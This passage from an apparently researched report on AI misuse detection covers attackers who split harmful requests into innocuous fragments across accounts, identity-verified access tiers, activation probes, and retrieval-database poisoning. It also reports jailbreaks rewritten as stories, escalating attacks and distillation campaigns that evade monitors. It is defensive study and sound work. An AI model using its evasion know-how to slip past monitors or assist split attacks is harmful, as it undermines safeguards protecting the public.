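| Retrieval by Liao and colleagues | Requests that seem to serve the same aim | Other tasks, also split into several requests |
| TwinGate, by Sun and colleagues | Requests that seem to serve the same aim | General instructions, some of them split |
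| Clustering by Brown and colleagues (2026) | Similar transcripts from any account | Coding-agent and web-chat transcripts |

The first three monitors require the company to know already which requests came from the same conversation or person, so they lose their evidence when the company cannot link a person's identities. The other three infer those links from the content of the requests, so they depend even more on malicious requests having something recognisable in common.

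The scores also depend on the choice of legitimate traffic, because a monitor can do well by recognising unusual subjects without detecting any plan. This was harder in the 2025 test by Brown and colleagues, where legitimate users also asked about biology and computer security. Magnet's failed attacks were also a difficult comparison because they began with the same aims as the successful ones, but the answers contained too few of the components that Magnet counts.

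None of the tests included users who obtained all the pieces for a harmless purpose. A combination's usefulness as evidence of harmful intent depends largely on how many such users there are. Liao and colleagues had no access to the private usage logs that could show how common split attacks are, and a company would need similar records to count the harmless users with matching histories.

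## The case for evidence from outside the conversation

Request histories stop helping when legitimate users have the same histories as attackers, or when the company can't tell which requests belong together. Some researchers conclude that the company then has to observe or control something other than text. It could ask users to prove who they are or what they have permission to do. It could also make new accounts expensive, delay its answers, restrict its answers to an approved list, or rely on checks when someone uses them.

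### Why the error bounds allow it

The error bounds cover only what a company can compute from its records of requests, so Sun and colleagues exclude independent evidence of identity, authorisation or how someone ran the resulting code.

A user who types "I am a nurse" has only added text, and an attacker can type the same thing. The company gains new evidence if it confirms a nursing licence with the body that issued it.

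Suppose a student and an attacker ask for A in identical words, and there is one malicious user for every 10,000 legitimate ones. The text doesn't change those odds. The company then adds a check that 95% of legitimate users and 20% of malicious users pass. Passing multiplies the odds of malice by 0.20/0.95, which lowers them from 1:10,000 to about 1:47,500. Failing multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16, which raises them to 1:625.

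If the company refuses everyone who fails the check, it stops 80% of malicious users and turns away 5% of legitimate ones. A classifier that read only the text would stop only 5% of malicious users while turning away the same share of legitimate ones. But most people who fail the check are still innocent, so failing may justify withholding an answer, but it is a very poor reason to accuse anyone.

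The check also loosens the law-matching bound. In the earlier example, where 2% of legitimate users matched attackers exactly, a 0.1% limit on false positives capped detection at 5% of attackers. If 95% of those matching users pass the check, only 0.1% of all legitimate users both match and fail. The company can then refuse everyone who matches and fails without exceeding its limit, which stops 80% of attackers.

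The value of a check depends on how much more often legitimate users pass it than malicious users do. A passport check mostly establishes that the user is a real person, and many criminals have passports. If 99% of legitimate users and 90% of malicious users pass, passing lowers the odds that a user is malicious only from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11,000. Proof that a security firm employs someone to do this kind of work is probably much better evidence. The passport check may still be worthwhile because it helps the company connect one person's requests.

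### Who gets fewer restrictions

OpenAI and Anthropic both give verified users more help with computer security and biology than they give the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the GPT-6 Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The public version helps review and repair code but, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate how to take advantage of a flaw.

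OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced capabilities. The group included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to extend access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of security requests from accounts it considers higher risk than from others.

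OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of Daybreak. Blue removes the separate filters that screen security requests to general-purpose models, and Red provides models trained specifically for security work. Applicants verify their identity and make legal declarations about their use, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in.

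Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company sells the same underlying model with different safeguards to the public, as Claude Fable 5.2, and to vetted organisations, as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three tiers of access for security work. Applicants to the lowest tier verify their identity or business and describe their work. An in-house team that wants to develop exploits must also document its employer's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of its expertise. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

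In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to specialised models. Organisations apply through their business agreements with OpenAI, and labs at US universities have a separate route. A different programme provides OpenAI's mainline models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show a research purpose that fits their institution's mission and to report any misuse or suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours.

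| Programme | Who can apply | What approval is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming security flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
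| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive security work, including finding flaws |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced flaw research and exploit testing |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Everyday biology research, with stricter monitoring than the Research level |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Research | Organisations | Frontier biology research |

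Approval can greatly change what a user gets. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue users. Removing the outside filters barely changed the result because the model itself still refused.

Outside such specialised work, the public may lose little. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that new safeguards cut false positives in cybersecurity by 60%. Part of that reduction came from letting everyone use the model to look for flaws, so the 60% figure doesn't show that the safeguards got that much better at recognising attackers.

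These results measure what users can do with the models rather than how many malicious applicants get approved, so they can't replace the invented 20% in the example above.

The programmes also mostly cover requests that safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic tells customers that they don't need verification for everyday secure development, and A, B and C look like everyday work. To apply the check to fragments, a company would have to ask for credentials before answering ordinary questions. If a million legitimate users ask for A and 5% of them fail the check, 50,000 people lose an answer that is harmless by itself. The check would be easier to justify for a specialised piece that few people need.

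### Costs, delays and checks on use

Sun and colleagues suggest putting a cost on each new identity, since an attacker with many accounts would pay it many times. A simple fee works badly because seven accounts at $20 each cost only $140, which is little to someone expecting a ransom, while a student might have to pay $20 to ask one question.

A better requirement is something that legitimate users already have and attackers would struggle to get repeatedly. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical photo ID and may ask for a live selfie, so a second identity usually requires a second person. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation must, among other things, have a business registration that is at least a year old. An established firm already meets that condition, but an attacker who sets up a shell company has to wait a year. Both requirements make it harder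 to spread requests over many accounts or replace a blocked one, though neither proves good intentions.

Delaying an answer gives the company time to check a credential, or to receive a report of an attack that changes how the request looks. It also slows down attackers who learn by trial and error. If each answer took two days, ten attempts in sequence would take twenty. But an attacker with ten accounts could make all ten attempts at once, so delays work better when new accounts are hard to get.

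Users also dislike waiting. Sun and colleagues point out that services try to show the first words of an answer as quickly as possible, and that a company can't take back text it has already sent. Users would probably accept a single wait before getting access more readily than a wait before every answer. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for the next, although high demand has slowed reviews for the latter.

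A check at the point of action has an advantage over all of these because the attacker has to put the pieces together before using them, so whoever does the checking can judge them together. A company that makes DNA to order can examine the sequence and the customer without knowing whether a chatbot helped with the design. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer even if every question the fraudster asked a chatbot looked innocent.

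AI companies can do some of this themselves when their models act on computers instead of only answering questions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a feature called auto-review checks actions that need elevated permissions before the model carries them out, and OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use it. But auto-review doesn't check a file that someone puts together from the answers to A, B and C and runs on their own machine.

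The last chance to stop a cyberattack is at the target. Fixing a flaw stops any attack that depends on it, no matter who planned the attack or how they got help. This is the best argument for giving defenders the strongest models first. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google, which fixed a high-severity vulnerability as a result.

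A company could also restrict the model to pre-approved outputs of the kind Glukhov and colleagues considered, but this would make the model less useful. A museum might accept that for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but a programmer wouldn't.

Anthropic uses a looser version of this idea for security firms that serve clients. With separate approval, a firm's staff can use the model on a client's behalf, but the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The client can't send prompts or see the model's raw output. This matters for fragments because unverified people could otherwise get around the check by asking their questions through a verified firm.

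### Objections

Identity checks link a person's legal name to their questions, which may concern their health, politics or employer. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it ask consumers for government identification and biometric data. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that the policy didn't explain exactly when Anthropic would ask. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reported that Anthropic promises on its support pages to use the data only to confirm identity and not to train models.

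That promise limits what the company does with the passport, but the company can still connect the passport to the conversations. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is developing a system that would instead run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This would help large customers more than it would help an individual with an embarrassing question. The privacy objection seems fairly weak for a professional who wants to develop exploits, but much stronger if the company extends the check to everyone who asks for A.

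Credentials also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their intentions. A biologist at a university outside the US can't use the academic route to GPT-Rosalind, and an independent security tester can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers. The US government also blocked foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, Techzine reported. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

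Supporters of verification can reply that filters already exclude many of these people. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals had been getting high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. Verification helps those who pass without making the others worse off, provided the company doesn't also tighten the public version. Anthropic's lowest tier is also open to individual researchers and people who hunt for software flaws for rewards. This reply doesn't work for fragments, because the public can currently get those answers and a new check would take them away.

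Attackers can steal credentials, and people with real ones can misuse them. If theft raised the share of malicious users who pass the credential check from 20% to 60%, passing would lower the odds of malice only to about 1 in 15,800, and refusing everyone who failed would stop 40% of attackers instead of 80%. A stolen account is also more dangerous than an ordinary one because it has fewer safeguards.

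The companies have tried to make theft harder. Besides OpenAI's hardware keys, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers and, from December 15, 2026, for the lowest tier too. Organisations in the higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks. OpenAI's biology terms require a named person to be responsible for insider threats. Much of this relies on customers to describe their own security honestly, and a background check may not catch an employee who turns malicious later. But a verified account at least gives the company one history to monitor and someone to hold responsible.

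The hardest objection is that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account. If such a model can answer A, B and C, restricting those answers elsewhere inconveniences students and barely affects attackers. Even an attacker who needs a company's model for C can get A and B from a downloaded one, leaving the company only C to judge.

Access controls are therefore worth having only for capabilities that freely available models lack, and those capabilities will change as the models improve. OpenAI expects attackers' capabilities to spread and says defenders have less and less time to prepare. If that is right, verified access gives defenders time to repair software before attackers catch up. A DNA supplier's checks don't have this weakness, because they work equally well on a customer who used a downloaded model.

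## Do a model's activations contain evidence that the text lacks?

Checks on identity and permission inconvenience people, so companies would rather extract more information from the requests they already receive. One way to try is to examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces for every token as it processes a request. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier researchers had found that harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters in the activations, and had built detectors on the assumption that the clusters reflect harmfulness itself. Supporters of probes hope that a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing represents a user's aim more clearly than the user's words do.

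A model computes its activations from the text it is given, so they can't contain any evidence about the user that the text lacks. A probe on those activations may well catch malicious requests that a text filter misses, but it can't distinguish a student from an attacker when both make the same request in the same words.

### From aim to text to activations

Evidence about a user's aim reaches a probe in two steps:

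aim → text → activations.

The user's aim influences what they type. The model then computes its activations from that text, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and perhaps some random numbers. The weights and random numbers don't depend on this user's aim, so by the data-processing inequality, the activations can't contain more information about the aim than the text does.

Suppose a probe flags a request whenever the model's activations fall in some set G. If the model is deterministic, the same text always produces the same activations, so the probe flags a fixed set of texts. A text classifier could flag the same set and would have the same error rates. The bound that total variation distance places on text classifiers therefore applies to probes too. If the model uses random numbers, the probe is a mixture of such classifiers and can't do better than the best of them.

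In this question, "text" has to mean everything the model receives. The activations can contain evidence that the user's words lack if the company includes the account's age in the model's hidden instructions, or if the model receives audio instead of a transcript. But a separate classifier could use the same input.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, an early language model that linguists were probing for knowledge of grammar. They proved that BERT's activations can't provide more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. The activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence if no two sentences produce the same activations, which they consider a mild assumption. A probe that reads only one layer, or only the last token, may get less information.

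They also argued that, in terms of information, a probe learning a task is no different from activations encoding the answer. A successful misuse probe may therefore have learned to infer the user's intent from activations that encode only the words, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already inferred that intent.

### Two worlds with identical activations

Sun and colleagues extend the argument from one request to everything the company receives. Their proof compares two worlds, like the two weeks at the start of the report. The records are identical in both worlds, but the answers to A, B and C are pooled in only one.

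The proof goes through the requests in order, with any random numbers that the company's system uses held fixed. The first request is the same in both worlds, so the system makes the same decision about it. The record before the second request is then also the same, so the second decision is the same, and likewise the third. If the system releases all three answers, the attack succeeds in one world and there is no attack in the other.

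This is their Proposition 2, which implies that the record can't show who pools answers or, for any system that sometimes releases all three answers, how often attacks succeed. A system that blocks everything prevents the attack, but its operators still can't tell which world they are in.

Proposition 3 lets the company compute anything from the record before each decision. If it runs the same requests through the same model, it gets the same activations in both worlds, so the next decision still has identical inputs. The model's logits (the scores used to choose the next token), candidate answers, and summaries of earlier requests are also the same in both worlds. Retraining the model after each request doesn't help either, because the company trains on the same data in both worlds and ends up with the same weights.

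The proposition applies only if these computations have no other connection to the pooling. A report from the attacker's computer showing all three answers in one file would break that condition, but the report itself would be new evidence, however the company used it.

The two worlds need not be equally likely. Suppose past investigations had shown that the answers to nine out of ten such sets of requests from new accounts ended up with one person. The company could then assume pooling and be right 90% of the time, but that accuracy would come from the investigations, and reading the activations wouldn't improve it. The propositions also don't establish how often real attackers leave the same record as strangers. If attackers usually write differently, the text contains evidence of their aim, and a probe might find it.

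### How a probe can beat a text classifier

Supporters of probes can accept this and still reasonably reply that the inequality applies to the best possible text classifier, which no company has. Real classifiers have limited computing power and training data, and they often miss evidence in the text.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the information a text contains from the information an observer can use. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no information in the standard sense but makes the information already there usable.

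To measure this, they first choose a family of predictors that the observer is able to use. A predictor's surprise is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the family's score is the lowest average surprise that any member achieves. Then

usable information = average surprise without the text − average surprise with the text.

If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, usable information may be much lower, and processing the text can increase it.

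Suppose a model receives requests to configure a firewall, which controls the machines that may connect to a network. Each request is to "allow" or "block" machines that are "trusted" or "unknown", and all four combinations are equally common. The malicious requests are those that allow unknown machines or block trusted ones. Each word appears equally often in malicious and legitimate requests, so a filter that can react to only one word has no usable information. But if one of the model's activations is high for exactly the two malicious combinations, an equally simple filter that reads this activation is always right. This second filter has 0.69 nats of usable information, all of which was already in the text.

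*Data Checklist* (2024) likewise explains that features in general can make existing information more usable without creating any. Processing can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may contain a lot of information that is so tangled that a particular classifier can use little of it.

Computation cannot extract evidence of the sender's aim from text that contains none. Xu and colleagues prove that if the text is statistically independent of the aim, it has zero usable information about the aim for every family of predictors. If students and attackers send requests for A with the same distribution of wordings, neither the wording nor the activations computed from it are evidence of which group the sender belongs to.

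A different Xu, in *The Oversight Gap*, provides a way to express this in percentage points, by writing the three-part shortfall described earlier as a formula:

1 − balanced accuracy = (1 − D)/2 + (D − d)/2 + [(1 + d)/2 − balanced accuracy].

D is the total variation distance between malicious and legitimate records. The smaller number d is the largest difference between detection rate and false-positive rate that any classifier of a given type could achieve. The first term is unavoidable, the second is due to the type of classifier, and the third is due to poor use of the evidence.

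Suppose D is 0.6, so that no classifier can exceed 80% balanced accuracy, and that a company compares a small text classifier with a probe:

| | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference its type could achieve (d) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 72% |
| Unavoidable shortfall | 20 points | 20 points |
| Shortfall from the type of classifier | 15 points | 5 points |
| Shortfall from poor use | 5 points | 3 points |

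The probe is 12 points better, and the unavoidable 20 points haven't changed.

Xu tested text-reading language models, not probes, but one experiment shows how large the second part can be. The leaked value was always the item that Xu's program had designated in advance from a set of equally plausible ones. The distance was therefore 1, and anyone who knew the designated items could have scored 100%. The models scored 49.8%, because the program's choices could not be inferred from general knowledge about addresses or blood groups. A company that has never learned some habit of its attackers is in a similar position.

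### What the model's weights add

A probe can reduce this second kind of shortfall because the model has learned from far more text than the company could label. Suppose the company has a thousand labelled requests, all in English, and a user writes in Welsh. A text classifier trained only on those requests has learned little that applies to Welsh. A model that learned both languages may produce similar activations for the same request in either, so a probe trained on the English requests may also work on the Welsh one.

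*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures how much an observer with limited data and possibly mistaken beliefs learns. It proves that this quantity need not obey the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information. Activations can therefore be more informative to such an observer than the text that produced them.

The weights do add knowledge about people in general. They might imply that users who phrase a request for A in a certain way are malicious in one case in 5,000 rather than one in 10,000. That estimate would be useful, but it is the same for everyone who uses that phrasing. The developers fixed the weights before this user typed anything, so the weights can't depend on what the user will do with the answer.

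A possible exception is a user who announced the plan in a public post that ended up in the training data. But the company would still need to connect the post to the account, and the evidence would come from the post and that connection.

### How well misuse probes work

Some probes detect little more than style. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. On new examples from the datasets used in training, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 43%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, with accuracies from 84% to 100%.

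The researchers then used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three of the models wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the reported cases. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words rather than harmfulness.

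More carefully trained probes do much better. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained 100 versions of each design, kept the one that did best on separate validation data, and tested it on types of data that differed from the training set. They compared the probes with Gemini models that read the text and gave a verdict:

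| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks that escalate over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

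Flash and the probe missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe wrongly flagged half as many harmless security requests. Flash was much better at catching escalating conversations and disguised attacks. The weighted average error, which heavily penalised flags on ordinary traffic, was 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Flash.

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models because Gemini had already computed the activations it used. Kramár and colleagues also tried sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe's results were least conclusive. This combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

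In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did.

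Combining the probe with the text classifier worked substantially better than using either alone. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, so each apparently picked up evidence that the other missed. This doesn't prove that activations contain evidence the text lacks, because the inequality allows a probe to find evidence in the text that one classifier overlooked.

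A combined system then monitored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without blocking anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness.

These results are impressive for catching harmful content, but they provide little evidence about detecting hidden intent. In the Gemini tests, security experts labelled the short requests as attacks or harmless questions, and the escalating conversations ended in openly malicious requests. Cunningham and colleagues graded attacks by whether Claude's answers contained harmful detail. In each case, a good enough reader could in principle recover most of the labels from the text. The harmless security requests in the Gemini tests included questions about famous past breaches and requests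 to check code for flaws, which resemble attacks but aren't requests for the same capability.

None of these three studies tested a probe on matched requests. Sun and colleagues used matched requests, but only to test defences that read text. Five of their eight scoring methods could tell requests for the pieces an attacker needs from unrelated traffic, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But all eight scored the attacker's own requests and matched ones almost identically, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.54. Better recognition of requests for these pieces would not have helped, since most of the methods already recognised them well.

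### What a test on matched requests could show

To show that a probe had closed a computational gap, researchers would need malicious and legitimate requests that differ by a known amount, as in Xu's experiments. They would train a probe and a text classifier on the same examples and test both on new ones. If the probe did better, it would have used evidence that the text classifier couldn't extract.

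Researchers could then give the text classifier more computing power. With enough of it, the classifier could run its own copy of the monitored model, compute the same activations and apply the same probe. If the probe's advantage disappeared as the classifier's computing power increased, the advantage came from computation rather than from evidence that the text lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure more directly what activations add. They train one predictor on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the activations, and the improvement shows how much usable information the activations add. Their baseline was a simple representation of each word without its context. For detecting misuse, the baseline could be the best text classifier the company can afford. The combined system of Cunningham and colleagues comes close to this test, since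 adding the probe improved on the text classifier. But they chose the combination's weights using the test data, and their text classifier was small.

No experiment could show that a probe had exceeded the information limit. When two requests and everything else the model receives are identical, the activations are identical apart from random noise, and so are the probe's scores. If requests from malicious and benign users vary but have the same distribution, a probe may do better than chance on a small sample by luck, but not on average. A probe that consistently separated supposedly matched requests would show that they weren't matched.

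This has happened with text classifiers. Every matched request in Sun and colleagues' data began with the same 162 characters, which the attacker's requests lacked. A simple word-based classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. When the researchers deleted those characters, the AUC fell to 0.49. Xu found a subtler flaw in an early version of the leak tests. Two leading language models had classified all 40 scenarios as impossible to judge from the text, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where Xu could compare them. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

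A probe that reads thousands of activations could easily exploit flaws like these. If researchers ruled them out and the probe still worked on requests from real users, the attackers' requests would have to differ from the legitimate ones in some way nobody had noticed. The company could use that difference until attackers learned to remove it.

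## How closely can malicious traffic match ordinary traffic?

The error bounds limit a classifier only to the extent that malicious and legitimate requests overlap. Researchers usually estimate this overlap by running a classifier on samples of both, so the estimate depends heavily on which legitimate requests they include.

### How the comparison group decides the score

Some chatbots search a database of documents before they answer, and an attacker who can add documents to the database can plant false answers. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, study an attacker who adds about ten unremarkable documents that together fill the search results for one question. They trained a classifier to recognise such batches on arrival. It distinguished attacks from ordinary documents in the database with an AUC of 1.00, but it had only learned to recognise areas that the database's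 existing filter covered poorly, where the attack documents had to be. When it had to distinguish attacks from legitimate uploads in equally obscure areas, its AUC was 0.46, no better than guessing. At a threshold that flagged 1% of a mixed stream of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the legitimate uploads in obscure areas.

A few matched requests in a large sample barely affect the AUC. Suppose a detector separates malicious requests perfectly from unrelated ones but can only guess when it compares them with matched ones. If matched requests make up a share m of the legitimate sample, then

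AUC = (1 − m) × 1 + m × 0.5 = 1 − m/2.

When 10% of requests are matched, the AUC is 0.95, about the same as the best monitors in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues. But under the law-matching bound, this detector could catch at most 10% of attackers at a 1% false-positive rate.

Misuse benchmarks differ greatly in how closely their harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a detector called HERALD on seven standard collections of harmless prompts, including general instructions, programming tasks, school maths and exam questions. HERALD let through more than 98.5% of them on average. It flagged none of the maths and programming prompts and 2.9% to 6.1% of the general instructions, depending on the model. A school maths problem looks nothing like a request for help with a crime, so these results are weak evidence of how HERALD would treat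 a security engineer's requests.

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on split harmless tasks and on copies of their harmful conversations in which the agent refuses to go along with the user. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models, although they were limited to flagging 10% of ordinary harmless conversations. The user is just as malicious in the copies, so a company might welcome the flags. But the flags evidently depended on what the user wanted as well as on what the agent did, which the comparison with ordinary conversations had not shown.

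*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tests Latent Guard, a detector that reads a model's activations, on harmful prompts matched with harmless ones. At the detector's published threshold, the share of harmful prompts it missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged added up to about 100% for every model, which is the total expected from flagging prompts at random.

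The match is even closer in the matched requests of Sun and colleagues, on which their scoring methods did no better than chance. But the researchers built this group themselves, just as Pathak and Sharma placed their obscure uploads where the attacks were. Such tests establish how a detector performs if matching users exist, but not how many of those users there are.

### Why overlap is hard to measure

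A classifier that works proves that two groups differ. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, explains this for software that tries to tell students' essays from machine-written ones. When the two kinds are equally common, accuracy has the same upper limit as in Xu's tests, so any classifier with accuracy a proves that

distance ≥ 2a − 1.

If a classifier is right 60% of the time, the distance is at least 0.2.

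A classifier that fails proves much less. At 50% accuracy, the formula implies only that the distance is at least zero, which is true of any two groups. The classifier may be bad at the task, like the one-word filter in the firewall example.

Pathak and Sharma go too far when they treat their classifier's failure as a measurement of a distance near zero. The classifier used numerical summaries of the documents' positions and similarities, and it never read the planted claim. They have a better argument for part of their conclusion, based on attacks they built by rotating the numerical representations of real documents. Rotation leaves the similarities among the documents unchanged, so a detector that uses only those similarities must fail, regardless of its training.

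Latent Guard also missed available evidence in its tests. In 13 models, the model's own refusals caught more harmful prompts than Latent Guard did when thresholds were set so that both flagged the same share of harmless prompts. The same measure, applied at a later point in the prompt, did better than the refusals in 12.

Sometimes two samples look alike only because the classifier's threshold is wrong. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) gives an example with two samples of 10,000 simulated observations. The samples come from the same source, except that about 1% of the second comes from a different one. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a classifier flagged 4,879 observations in the first sample and 4,850 in the second. At a threshold of 0.7, it flagged 13 in the first and 75 in the second.

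That second result also gives a lower bound on the distance. The flagged shares differ by 0.62 percentage points. Subtracting a margin of about 0.15 points for sampling error gives a distance of at least 0.0047, with 95% confidence, if the researcher chose the threshold in advance. The true distance in this example is just under 0.01. Michel and Näf also provide a method that searches all thresholds and accounts for the search in its margin.

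A company could easily make the same mistake with its own traffic and conclude that malicious requests look just like ordinary ones. If only 1% of malicious requests have some telltale feature, a classifier at the usual threshold may fail to separate the two groups, even though a stricter threshold would pick out requests that are several times as common among attackers as among ordinary users.

No similar method gives a maximum for the distance without further assumptions, because someone may always find a better classifier. Researchers can get a maximum if they control how the data are generated, as Xu did by tossing a fair coin. A company doesn't control how attackers write. Its sample of attackers is also biased, because it mostly knows about the ones it detected, who probably differ more from ordinary users than undetected attackers do.

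Two real groups are unlikely to match exactly. Michel and Näf point out that with enough data, a good enough classifier will find some difference between almost any two samples. The size of the difference and the choice of legitimate users to measure it against matter more than whether a difference exists. Garland proves that if an institution promises every individual a false-positive rate of at most 1%, its detection rate cannot exceed 1% plus the distance between the target and the person who most resembles the target. If that distance is 0.05, the detection rate is at most 6%, even if everyone else is easy to tell apart from the target.

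Overlap also depends on what the company records. In the database study, legitimate uploads on an obscure subject turned up in searches by many users, while the attack documents turned up almost only for the question they targeted. In one test, a detector that monitored searches caught all 300 attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. Pathak and Sharma expect it to do worse when many people ask the targeted question.

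### An experiment with real conversations

Khilar measured overlap with real users' messages while studying distillation, the copying of a model from its answers. A distillation campaign needs thousands of answers rather than a few, but it raises the same statistical problem.

Khilar developed the detectors on about a million WildChat messages, then fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. Each internet address counted as an account. A test covered up to 252 accounts, including the campaign's 50, which together sent about 1,640 messages a week. No account sent more than an ordinary user, and in the development weeks, monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of campaigns.

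Khilar's better detectors compare accounts with each other. They use an encoder to measure how the meaning of each account's messages differs from that of the previous month's traffic. One detector looks for a group of accounts concentrated on a subject. Another looks for accounts that depart from normal in the same direction, regardless of how far each one departs. If fifty accounts each spend half their messages on maths, the second detector can still find what they have in common.

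The detectors' thresholds came from past weeks and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the 17 later weeks they produced these results:

| What the 50 accounts sent | Caught by the concentration detector | Caught by the direction detector |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from a training dataset | 86% | 100% |
| Half maths problems, half real users' messages | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' messages, half of them about maths | 0% | 4% |
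| Random messages from real users | 0% | 0% |
| *False alarms without a campaign* | *1.8%* | *1.9%* |

The campaigns became harder to detect as their messages came to resemble real ones. A 4% detection rate is hardly better than the false-alarm rate. The direction detector's detection rate on the dataset campaign also fell from 98% to 32% when a growing campaign was already present in the weeks used to set the threshold.

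Campaigns that resembled ordinary users yielded less useful training data, however. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Training on 3,000 answers from the dataset campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, while the campaign of real messages raised it by only 2.2. Among campaigns that escaped every detector, the largest gain was 4.4 points, or 42% of the dataset campaign's gain.

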